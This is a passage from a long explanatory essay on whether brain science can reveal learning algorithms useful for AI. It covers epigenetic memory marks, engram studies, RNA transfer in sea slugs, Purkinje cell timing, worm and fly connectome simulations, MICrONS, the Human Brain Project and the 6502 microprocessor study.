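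These marks can't be the lasting record, because methylation in the hippocampus returns to normal within a day. In 2010 the same laboratory looked at the frontal cortex, which rats increasingly rely on as a memory ages. The gene for calcineurin, another memory suppressor, had gained methylation a day after training and still had it after 30 days. Thirty days after training, each of three drugs that block methylation impaired the memory. The same treatment one day after training had no effect on memory when rats were tested the next day or a month later.

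This is good evidence that methylation helps keep an old memory available, but much weaker evidence that the marks encode the memory. When the researchers sequenced a stretch of DNA with 59 CpG sites, they found some methylation in about 18 per cent of the copies from trained rats and 12 per cent of those from untrained rats. The marks were scattered at random among the sites. This looks more like a general adjustment of the gene's activity than a code in which each site means something. The drugs also affect methylation throughout the genome, so experiments with them can't show which gene mattered.

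### Which neurons join a memory

Only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region take part in any one memory, and researchers call this group an engram. In 2024 Giulia Santoni, Johannes Gräff and colleagues investigated whether chromatin influences which neurons join an engram. They studied the lateral amygdala of mice, a region important for learning what to fear.

*Writing the Engram* (2025) reports that neurons in this region naturally differ in how many acetyl groups they carry at one position on a histone, and that those that became active when a memory formed had more of them. When the researchers made some neurons produce extra acetylating enzymes, those neurons joined the engram more often than their neighbours, while neurons with less of the enzymes tended to be left out. The extra acetylation also made cells more excitable, and silencing the altered neurons with light prevented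 the mice from showing the memory.

Other chromatin enzymes influence the selection. *Kdm4a is an activity downregulated barrier to generate engrams for memory separation* screened 117 genes connected with histone methylation in the mouse hippocampus and found that one of them, Kdm4a, normally limits which neurons join an engram.

Chromatin therefore seems to have a part in the learning algorithm, but it could be a short part. *Synaptic and intrinsic plasticity within overlapping lateral amygdala ensembles following fear conditioning* summarizes the prevailing view, in which synapses encode the memory while the excitability of cells affects its strength and which cells receive it. A program could do the same with one extra number per neuron:

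```
score   = input + readiness
members = the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest scores
```

A neuron with an input of 0.6 and a readiness of 0.3 beats one with an input of 0.7 and a readiness of 0.1. The program doesn't need to simulate histones or enzymes, but whoever writes it has to know what sets the readiness. A random number generator is enough if readiness fluctuates at random, but if it depends on what the animal did earlier that day, there is another rule to discover.

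The experiments with acetylating enzymes don't settle this, because the enzymes act on many genes at once. A later study from Gräff's laboratory, *Manipulating Engram Histone Acetylation Alters Memory Consolidation* (2025), still lists the causal role of acetylation in specific memories as an open problem.

### Editing one gene

The same laboratory then changed the chromatin of a single gene, and only in neurons that had been active around the time of learning. In *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025) targeted Arc, a gene that helps to regulate synaptic plasticity. They used a version of the gene-editing protein Cas9 that finds a chosen stretch of DNA but can't cut it, and attached it to a part that either represses or activates genes.

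A virus carried the instructions for this tool into the hippocampus of male mice. The mice drank an antibiotic that kept the tool switched off. The researchers withdrew the antibiotic three days before fear training and restored it immediately afterwards, so that only neurons active in this window would make the tool. The window was long enough to include some neurons unrelated to the training. Control mice received the same tool without a guide to Arc.

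| Change to Arc | Edited mice | Control mice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repressed from training onwards | 9 | 9 | Less freezing two days later |
| Activated, after deliberately weak training | 11 | 9 | More freezing |
| Activated, with no shock at all | 8 | 9 | No difference |
| Activated four days after training | 10 | 9 | More freezing |
| Repressed four days after training | 12 | 16 | Less freezing |

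The effect was also reversible. The researchers activated Arc in 15 mice, tested them, and then had eight of them produce a protein that pulls the tool off the DNA. Those eight froze less on a second test, while the other seven froze about as much as before. The mice moved normally throughout and showed no sign of a change in general anxiety.

Coda and colleagues conclude that chromatin at this one site is necessary and sufficient to regulate the expression of a memory. That is fair if "regulate" means turning expression down or up. The most informative result is that activating Arc did not make mice afraid of the box if they had never received a shock. The edit changed how strongly a memory affected behaviour but did not supply the memory. Presumably the same edit would strengthen a memory of a different box.

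The groups were small, and some comparisons used one-tailed tests, which reach statistical significance more easily. The researchers also point out that they tested one site, in one brain region, with one task. Activating a gene with an artificial protein doesn't prove that the chemical mark improves recall, since the protein also increases the gene's activity directly. Their best evidence for the mark's role is a further experiment in which they replaced the artificial activator with a natural acetylating enzyme and recall also improved.

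### RNA from trained sea slugs

A more radical claim is that RNA can transfer a memory from one animal to another. Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested this in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*. They used *Aplysia*, a sea slug with only about 20,000 neurons (Carney, 2018, *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia*). A light touch makes the animal withdraw its siphon, a tube through which it expels water. After two days of repeated shocks to the tail, it keeps the siphon withdrawn for much longer.

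The researchers extracted RNA from the nervous systems of shocked animals and injected it into animals that had never been shocked. A day later, they measured the recipients' response to a light touch. Some recipients also got a drug that blocks DNA methylation.

| Animals | Number | Average withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31 | 1.2 seconds |
| Trained with shocks | 34 | 56.4 seconds |
| Injected with RNA from untrained animals | 7 | 5.4 seconds |
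| Injected with RNA from trained animals | 7 | 38.0 seconds |
| The same RNA, plus an inactive solution | 3 | 35.7 seconds |
| The same RNA, plus the methylation blocker | 7 | 1.4 seconds |

RNA from trained animals also made sensory neurons in a dish fire 57 per cent more spikes in response to a current, while sensory neurons treated with RNA from untrained animals fired 36 per cent fewer. RNA from trained animals had no clear effect on motor neurons. Both results match what real training does to these cells. The average strength of the synapses between sensory and motor neurons did not change significantly, although five of the 32 treated synapses strengthened by more than 150 per cent.

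*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019) calls this the strongest challenge yet to the idea that synapses store memories. The result is surprising, but there are two reasons to be careful. In the 1960s, several laboratories claimed to have transferred memories with RNA or by cannibalism, and others repeatedly failed to reproduce their results. The groups in the 2018 study were also very small, and one had only three animals.

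Even if the effect is real, the RNA may carry very little information. Sensitization only makes the animal more responsive, so one number per animal could describe it. A chemical that nervous systems produce after injury could have the same effect without being a record of the shocks. The control animals had received no shocks, so the comparison can't distinguish memory from a general reaction to harm. A much better test would use donors that had learned different things, such as to fear one of two smells. If recipients feared the same smell as their donors, the RNA would have to carry information about which smell it was.

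### A neuron that learns an interval

The best evidence that a single cell stores a specific fact comes from the cerebellum. If a tone always comes a fixed fraction of a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just in time. The timing depends on Purkinje cells, large neurons that normally fire 40 to 80 times a second and hold back the blink. After training, they pause their firing when the tone sounds, which lets the eyelid close.

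Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, analysed recordings from ferrets with surgically disconnected forebrains. Electrical pulses replaced the tone and the air puff, at intervals of 0.15 to 0.45 seconds. In one experiment the researchers recorded from ten cells for up to four hours, with a trial every 15 seconds, until the pause appeared. The pause started and ended later when the trained interval was longer. A single burst of incoming signals was enough to trigger the whole pause, and further bursts did not alter it.

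In most theories, the timing comes from the circuit before the Purkinje cell. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* (2026) reviews these theories, in which granule cells respond to the tone after different delays and the Purkinje cell only has to learn which of them are active at the right moment. But some of the ferrets learned even when the researchers stimulated the granule cells' output fibres directly, so that all the signals arrived together. Blocking inhibition from nearby cells did not prevent the pause, but blocking one type of receptor on the Purkinje cell did. These results strongly suggest that the interval is stored inside the Purkinje cell.

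Nobody has found the molecule that stores the learned time interval. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* describes one hypothesis, in which the tone starts a chain of chemical reactions and learning selects components that make the chain run at the right speed. *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell* (2020) says the mechanism is still debated. Stimulating fibres with electrodes may also reveal an ability that the cerebellum seldom uses in a normal animal, where it can use granule cells that fire at different times instead.

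The amount of information involved is small. Animals can learn to time a blink for intervals from about 0.1 to 2 seconds. If a cell could distinguish intervals that differ by 15 per cent, it would have about 21 to choose from, and storing one would take between four and five bits. A programmer could model this by giving each artificial neuron an adjustable delay, and some researchers already train networks with such delays. This would add a new rule to the list of learning rules, but the rule would be easy to write down.

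### Gallistel's case and the synaptic reply

Randy Gallistel, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, thinks the Purkinje cell shows how memory works in general. He argues that brains store facts such as durations, distances and directions, and must store them in a form they can compute with. A computer can add two numbers because each has a definite place in memory. Gallistel doubts that the strength of a synapse could represent a number in this way, because it reflects many past events mixed together. He thinks neurons store facts in molecules inside the cell and not at all in changes to synapses.

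*The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) collects evidence that makes this view more plausible. Animals that become ill 12 hours after tasting something new will avoid the taste, although the timing rule for synapses works over milliseconds. Animals also seem to do arithmetic with time. In one experiment, they learned that an outcome came five seconds after a first cue ended. The researchers then paired the first cue with a second that followed it. The animals responded more strongly to the second cue than to the first, even though the second had never come before the outcome. This makes sense if they remembered the interval and worked out that the outcome would follow the second cue sooner. Pigeons do something similar with space. If they know where landmark B and food each are relative to landmark A, they can use B alone to find the food.

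Defenders of synaptic memory can explain some of this. Eligibility traces stretch the time window from milliseconds to seconds, and in the taste experiments a chemical change in the cortex bridges delays of up to three hours. They also have direct evidence from experiments that altered synapses. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues created a fear memory in rats by pairing a shock with light that stimulated one pathway into the amygdala. They removed the memory by weakening that pathway's synapses and restored it by strengthening them. In 2015 another team shrank the synaptic spines that had grown while mice learned a movement, and the mice lost that skill but not another.

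Gershman replies that such experiments can't separate storing a memory from expressing it. Cutting the cable to a printer stops the printing, even though the documents were never stored in the cable. A 2015 study by Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues supports this distinction. They gave mice a drug that prevented synapses from strengthening after fear training. The mice seemed to have forgotten, but they froze when the researchers activated the engram cells with light. Whatever survived without the stronger synapses might be a molecule in the cells, as Gallistel would expect, or the pattern of connections between cells, which is how Ryan's team interpreted it.

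LLMs weaken Gallistel's argument about the form of memory. They store dates, distances and the positions of cities as connection weights, spreading each fact over many weights that also help store other facts. They can still combine two of these facts to answer a new question, though not always reliably. So a system can compute with facts that are stored in shared connection strengths. This removes the main reason to think that brains couldn't do the same, though it doesn't show that they do, and it doesn't affect the evidence from Purkinje cells.

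### Gershman's combination

If molecules store memories, it is odd that brains use so much energy to change synapses. Gershman cites an estimate that these changes could take around 10 per cent of the energy the cortex uses. He proposes that molecules and synapses each store a different part of memory. Molecules inside the cell would store a generative model, which describes how causes in the world produce what the animal senses. Synapses would store an inference model, which works backwards from what the animal senses to the likely cause.

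Suppose a mouse hears a rustle. Its generative model contains three facts: a predator is near 20 per cent of the time, a predator causes a rustle with probability 0.9, and the wind causes one with probability 0.1 when no predator is there. The exact calculation is

```
predator and rustle:      0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
no predator and rustle:   0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
chance of a predator:     0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69
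```

With thousands of possible causes, a brain can't do this sum every time it hears something. The inference model is a shortcut that goes straight from the sound to a guess q. Both models learn by reducing one quantity, the free energy:

F = q · ln(q / 0.18) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / 0.08)

F is 1.43 if the mouse guesses 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 1.35 at the correct answer of 0.69. Synaptic plasticity lowers F by improving the guess. Molecular plasticity lowers it further, on average over many experiences, by correcting the facts the guess is based on, for example if rustles turn out to be more common than the model implies.

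The theory gives both kinds of plasticity a purpose, but no experiment has shown that cells divide the work in this way. Older theories with the same mathematics, including predictive coding, put both models in the synapses. If Gershman is right, neuroscientists will have to change where they look for memories. It would hardly matter for AI which theory is correct, because machine learning researchers have trained paired generative and inference models since the 1990s. They store both as ordinary weights, and the algorithm is already in textbooks.

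### How much the marks could hold

The human genome has about 28 million CpG sites. If each is either methylated or not, one set of them could hold 28 million bits:

```
one cell:                  28 million bits           = 3.5 MB
all neurons in a brain:    3.5 MB × 86 billion       ≈ 300,000 TB
list of all synapses:      (from the earlier sum)    ≈     460 TB
```

Methylation therefore has room for over 600 times as much information as a list of the brain's connections, and histone marks would add more. But this is the maximum capacity, and the brain may use much less. Neurons of the same type have very similar marks, neighbouring sites tend to match, and nobody has found a mechanism that marks chosen sites one at a time. In the fear experiments, the marks appeared at random sites within a gene. If only the gene's overall activity matters, each learning-related gene may hold just a few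 bits per cell.

Inherited design, however, has to pass through a single fertilized egg, so the 86 billion separate copies in the brain's neurons don't count. That leaves 3.5 megabytes from each parent, which is less than half a per cent of the genome's 775 megabytes, or about 4 per cent of the 83 megabytes that natural selection seems to preserve.

Even this is far too generous, because mammals erase most of their methylation twice in each generation, once in the early embryo and again in the cells that will become eggs or sperm. As the brain grows, enzymes restore marks by following instructions in the genome, so a description of the brain that includes the genome doesn't have to list them separately. A hundred or so "imprinted" genes do keep a mark that shows which parent they came from, but each parent's body makes these marks anew according to its sex, and the genome specifies how.

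A few marks may escape erasure by accident. If one site in twenty did, a parent would pass on 175 kilobytes, enough in principle to hold several important ideas. But natural selection can build a complicated mechanism only if improvements last for many generations. If a mark had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each generation, only about one in 200 would be left after 50 generations. Some experiments suggest that RNA in mouse sperm passes on effects of a father's stress or diet, usually for a generation or two. Those effects, if they hold up, adjust the brain but don't supply its design.

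### Testing the epigenetic objection

The critic who argued with Byrnes in 2025 guessed that the pieces of the algorithm outside the genes might be epigenetic. Byrnes replied that the epigenome holds "much much less design information than the genome", and invited correction. The arithmetic strongly supports him on inherited design. He could have claimed more, because the epigenome could carry only a little of this information, and almost all of that is either erased or specified by the genes.

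To prove the critic right, researchers would have to change the marks in an egg or sperm without changing the DNA, and get an animal that looks healthy but can't learn properly. Its descendants would have to inherit the problem for many generations, and restoring the marks would have to cure it. These results would show that the marks carry a part of the learning algorithm that the genome cannot rebuild.

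Cloning comes fairly close to this experiment, and the results so far favour Byrnes. A clone such as Dolly gets its DNA from a body cell, whose marks are very different from those of an egg or sperm. Many clones die before birth because the egg fails to reset the marks properly. But the survivors can learn. South Korea's customs service has trained cloned dogs to sniff out drugs. If essential parts of the algorithm were in marks that only eggs and sperm carry, these dogs should have been untrainable.

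The critic was partly right that the cell's own machinery matters. Mechanisms inside neurons could make the inherited design harder to discover, though they don't make it longer. A researcher who measured every connection and spike in a brain might find that two neurons with the same inputs learned different things, and be unable to tell why.

This possibility is also testable. Suppose somebody could copy a trained animal's connections and synaptic strengths into a detailed simulation. If the simulation remembered what the animal had learned and kept learning at the same rate, it wouldn't need variables from inside the cell nucleus. If it failed until researchers added each cell's chromatin or RNA, neuroscientists would have missed a part of the learning algorithm that wiring diagrams can't show.

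## What the worm's wiring diagram and the large brain projects delivered

The worm *C. elegans* seems the obvious animal for testing how much a copy of a nervous system's connections can do, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists published its complete wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, researchers still have no agreed simulation that does what the worm does. Byrnes disagrees with people who conclude from this that the human brain's learning algorithm must be very far from being found, because he thinks understanding a nervous system is much harder than finding a learning algorithm.

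### A worm with a complete map

John White and colleagues took 15 years to make the first map of the worm's wiring, tracing neurons through printed microscope photographs with coloured pens. The map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that pass current directly between cells, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). It combined slices from several animals. Later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, although mostly the same neurons touch each other.

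The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, and often not whether one excites or inhibits the other. This matters even in a circuit of three cells. Suppose neuron A excites C directly with strength 0.5, and also acts on it through B, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7:

```
B excites C:     0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 =  1.06
B inhibits C:    0.5 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.06
```

Neuron A could strongly excite neuron C or hardly affect it, and the wiring diagram would be the same. The genes that a neuron expresses give clues to whether it excites or inhibits other neurons, but some worm neurons send both kinds of signal to the same partner.

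Researchers have measured few of the missing numbers. Most worm neurons don't seem to fire spikes, and recording one electrically requires cutting through the worm's tough outer layer and holding the animal still. Modellers therefore borrow values from other species or adjust them until the simulation looks right. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, an updated map from 2011, warned that wiring alone might not be enough to understand a nervous system, though it was probably necessary.

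OpenWorm, an open project begun in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. But signals in it travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm cannot react to what it touches or smells. Learning is still a future goal. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also sends sensory signals back to the neurons. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, in a body with 96 muscles, and its makers tuned the connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a complete digital copy of the worm's nervous system.

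Other modellers have set less ambitious goals. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for at most about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, covers only a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement.

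### Signals that the wiring doesn't show

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported the best measurement of what the worm's wiring diagram leaves out. They engineered worms in which light could activate any neuron, and in which every neuron glowed more brightly when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the other neurons in the head. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 showed a reliable response by a strict statistical standard.

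Directly connected pairs of neurons were more likely to respond, as the map suggests. But many of these pairs reliably did not respond, and some neurons reacted strongly to cells they weren't directly connected to. The team also simulated the worm from its wiring and compared the predicted and measured responses using R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average response every time. The simulation scored below 0. Using the best-fitting strength and sign for every known connection improved the score, but the agreement was still poor.

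Part of the explanation is that neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it excited several distant cells. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides properly, those responses shrank or vanished. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, some within a second. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides yet.

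The atlas shows why researchers had not built a working simulation of the worm after 40 years with the map. The map lacked most of the numbers that a simulation needs and one of the channels through which the neurons communicate. This doesn't prove that wiring is a poor guide in general. The engineered worms were sluggish, and the simulation could have failed because of its assumptions about how fast neurons respond. Drifting chemicals also suit an animal one millimetre long, and may be slower or weaker in a mammal's brain.

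### The fruit fly goes faster

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Simulations of the fly have already done better than those of the worm, although its brain has several hundred times as many neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues built one of the first in 2024 with almost no biological detail. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, they gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to

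w = k × s × n

Here n is the number of synapses, s is +1 or −1 depending on the neurotransmitter, and k is a single constant for the whole brain. For example, if k is 0.3 millivolts, a connection of 20 excitatory synapses raises the next cell's voltage by 6 millivolts. This crude model predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

For their 2024 model, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues trained a simulated network of 64 types of cell from the fly's visual system to detect motion in films. They took the connections from the map and used backpropagation to set the 734 numbers it left unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. They had not fitted the model to any recordings of neurons, but the activity of its simulated cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Turaga told Michigan Public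 (2024) that scientists can now start with a guess about how the fly brain might work before anyone makes a measurement.

This is a success for wiring diagrams, with two limits. It worked because researchers knew what the circuit was for, which they don't know for most of the cortex. And because a fly's motion detectors are largely innate, backpropagation stood in for evolution, so the model is not evidence of how flies learn.

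### The fly that was not uploaded

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating. The company plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the steps. An event such as touching sugar activates sensory neurons in the model, and the model runs for 15 milliseconds. A program then reads a few hand-picked neurons and converts their activity into commands such as "turn left" or "groom". The simulated body's existing controllers carried out these commands, so the brain model did not control the legs directly. A short script with rules such as "if there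 is dust, groom" would have produced much the same video.

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made the same point by connecting a simulation of the worm's wiring to the virtual fly body and training the combination to walk. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering and also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, concedes in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". Carboncopies promotes brain emulation, and its article *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for agreed standards of success.

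The same problem came up again in September, after the release of a male fly's wiring diagram. The diagram covers over 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that controls the legs. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that programmers soon had it playing Doom. Mineault examined several of these demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. In one, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator admitted that the fly had learned a single track and could not play others.

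Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues provide much stronger evidence in their October 2026 preprint, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, because they compared the real wiring with scrambled wiring. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using the settings of Shiu's model and no training. Twenty virtual flies then searched nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls.

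| Version of the fly | Average number of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.3 |
| Same number of connections per neuron, partners shuffled | 5.8 |
| Measured wiring, mushroom body disabled | 3.5 |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.2 |

So the particular pattern of connections matters a great deal, at least for this task. The researchers still had to write rules that convert odours into sensory activity and motor activity into steps. They also tested 15 pathways with known functions, and only seven passed every criterion. Some failures had clear causes. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the leg muscle's motor neuron, because the model lacked the gap junction through which the two mainly communicate in a real fly. When the researchers added one by hand, the signal got through.

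### A correct learning rule that didn't work

The most useful result on learning algorithms comes from the same virtual fly. Earlier experiments had shown that flies learn to avoid an odour when dopamine weakens the synapses between the Kenyon cells, which represent the odour, and the mushroom body's output neurons. Minnick and colleagues added this rule to the model, and the virtual fly learned to turn away from an odour it had previously approached.

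But training did not help to tell odours apart when the wiring was exactly as mapped. About 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells responded to either of two test odours, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The two odours activated nearly the same cells, so training on one weakened the response to both by 18 to 19 per cent. The researchers then reduced the output of one class of neuron to 15 per cent of its original strength, which made the Kenyon cells as selective as real ones. After this change, training cut the response to the trained odour by about a third and had much less effect on an odour that shared no inputs with it.

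Anyone testing the rule in the first version of the model might have concluded that the rule was wrong, when the fault was in the strength of one class of connections. This is an example of a nearly complete algorithm performing far worse than a complete one. Experimenters found the rule by training flies and measuring how their synapses changed, not by reading it off the wiring diagram.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

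Of the large brain projects, MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) aimed most directly to help AI. A research agency of the US intelligence services funded it in the hope of finding better learning algorithms. Its main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025.

Researchers showed films to a mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into thousands of slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and used software to trace the cells. The volume, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. People have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons.

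One of the 2025 papers found that neurons that respond to similar features of a film are more likely to connect, even after controlling for how close their branches come to each other. Hebb's rule would produce this pattern, since neurons with similar responses are often active together. But the researchers found the same pattern in artificial networks they had trained by backpropagation to recognize images, so it can't show which rule the cortex used. The neurons may also have connected first for other reasons and come to respond alike because of those connections.

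A static map can reveal slightly more about the learning rule when two neurons share two synapses, because both synapses have experienced the same activity in the sending and receiving cells. If the rule depended only on that activity, the two synapses should end up equally large. In 2022 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues measured such pairs in an earlier MICrONS volume. Synapses there fell roughly into a small and a large group, and the two synapses in a pair tended to belong to the same group. Within a group, however, their exact sizes were nearly unrelated. So the shared activity seems to influence which group a synapse belongs to, while chance or some local process determines its exact size. The measurements don't show what makes a synapse switch groups.

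A wiring diagram resembles the final weights of a trained network. Someone with those weights can run the network without knowing how it was trained. To identify the learning rule, researchers need to see the weights change, but they can slice a brain only once, so each brain gives them a single snapshot.

### What the Human Brain Project promised

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who first led the Human Brain Project, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union launched the project in October 2013 with a planned budget of around a billion euros over a decade. The project aimed to combine data from many laboratories into models of ever larger parts of the brain, and eventually the whole human brain, for use in medicine and computing. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its aims and management. In 2015 the project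 replaced its executive committee, which included Markram, and then turned towards building shared tools.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, having spent about 600 million euros without simulating a human brain. It did produce a detailed three-dimensional atlas of human brain areas and EBRAINS, a collection of data and software. Its engineers developed two large computers with neuron-like circuits, and its doctors began testing personalized brain models as a guide to epilepsy surgery.

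This was a failure by the standard of the original promise, but that promise had little to do with how brains learn. A simulation assembled from measured cells and connections learns only if somebody gives it a learning rule. A few theorists within the project worked on such rules. In 2020 Guillaume Bellec, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues published a method called e-prop, which trains networks of spiking neurons with eligibility traces but gives each neuron its own teaching signal instead of broadcasting one signal to all of them. E-prop performed nearly as well as backpropagation on several tasks. The work was a small part of the programme, and it needed mathematics and modest simulations rather than a model of the whole brain.

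### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether neuroscientists' methods would find the algorithm given perfect data, using a machine that people understand completely. They simulated the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early Apple and Commodore computers, while it ran the starting stages of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had its full wiring diagram and could record all 3,510 transistors without noise.

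First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and disabling about as many others made no difference. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that only that game happened to need at that point, so it would be a mistake to call the ones that stopped Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors".

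Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors was closely related to the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although no transistor has the job of representing brightness. A search for common patterns in the recordings did pick out the clock that keeps the processor in step and the signals for reading and writing memory. What the methods missed was the way the processor is organized, which takes only a few lines to describe:

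```
repeat:
    instruction = memory[counter]
    counter = counter + 1
    carry out instruction
```

A full description would also define the chip's 56 kinds of instruction, but it would still be far shorter than a list of what every transistor does.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscience. Three games are a very narrow set of behaviours, and an experimenter who could feed the chip simple programs would probably learn much more. Brains also survive the loss of single neurons far better than a chip survives the loss of a transistor. Most importantly for finding a learning algorithm, a processor doesn't learn, so the study could not test methods that track synapses while an animal practises. The study does show that standard analyses can fail to find a system's short underlying description even when the data are complete.

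### Does failure with 302 neurons show how far away the algorithm is?

Difficulty doesn't simply rise with the number of cells, as the fly shows, so even if scientists can't explain the worm's 302 neurons, they may still be able to explain billions. The worm's nervous system is small because nearly every neuron has its own job, which leaves few repeated parts for researchers to generalize from. The effort has also been modest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and the worm has never had a large, coordinated programme.

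More fundamentally, the pessimistic inference relies on the worm, which is a good guide to the difficulty of copying a particular nervous system but a poor one to the difficulty of building a general learner. The worm modellers' main obstacle has been thousands of unknown connection strengths and signs. If the cortex learns from scratch, someone building a counterpart doesn't have to measure these, because the learning algorithm sets them.

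Byrnes makes this distinction with a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces a rhythm in a crab's stomach. Neuroscientists have studied it for decades and still struggle to explain how its cells and chemicals produce the rhythm, yet a programmer can write a rhythm in one line of code. Byrnes argues that people should be able to understand what any useful brain circuit does and write their own code to do the same thing. He even expects the principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than the complete design of a worm's nervous system. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, whereas any quirk of a worm neuron might be an accident or might help the worm survive a situation that arises once in several generations.

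The crab example gives Byrnes's argument less support than it needs. Programmers can replace the crab's circuit because they can see that its output is a rhythm, but nobody knows what the cortex's circuit computes. Builders can test a system against known abilities, such as holding a conversation, but those abilities don't reveal the procedure that produces them. The 6502 example has the same problem. People who have the chip's manual can write a program that imitates it without studying its transistors, just as Byrnes would predict, but neuroscientists have no manual for the brain, and Jonas and Kording's methods did not recover the chip's. Byrnes has called his optimism about the cortex a gut feeling without much justification.

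The worm doesn't support Byrnes's case much either. It can learn, for instance, to approach a smell that has come with food, but simulations of it don't yet do this convincingly. Byrnes could plausibly reply that such learning consists of special-purpose adjustments, like the counter that makes a winning mouse more aggressive. If so, the worm isn't evidence for or against a simple algorithm in the cortex.

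"Understanding the brain" may also be a standard that nobody ever meets. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* (2018) that neuroscientists who say they understand almost nothing are usually describing how much one person can grasp. He calculates that knowledge growing at 3.5 per cent a year would increase a thousandfold in 200 years, but he expects that neuroscientists will still laugh at the idea that they understand the brain. If he is right, they could say they don't understand it even after somebody had built a machine that learns as the cortex does.

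Byrnes's distinction is therefore sound and removes a reason for pessimism, but it gives no reason to think that learning rules will be easy to find. Experiments designed to look for those rules, such as the ones on dopamine in the striatum, plateau potentials in the hippocampus and error signals in dendrites, are better evidence of how hard they are to find. Individual laboratories did most of that work, a few cells or synapses at a time. The large projects mostly mapped connections or simulated activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that even their survey of brain emulation offers only a glimpse of plasticity. A project of similar size aimed at learning rules would have to measure the strengths of many thousands of synapses in a living animal, record what the cells on both sides were doing, and measure the same synapses again after the animal had learned something.

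## How earlier ideas from brain science reached AI

At least one finding from recordings of single neurons has led to AI that people use every day, but it took about half a century. Experiments on cats in the late 1950s inspired the layout of convolutional networks, which are now used to sort photographs on phones and look for tumours in medical scans. Forecasters can use this history as one well-documented case of how slowly or suddenly an idea from brain science can become useful.

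### From cats to cheques

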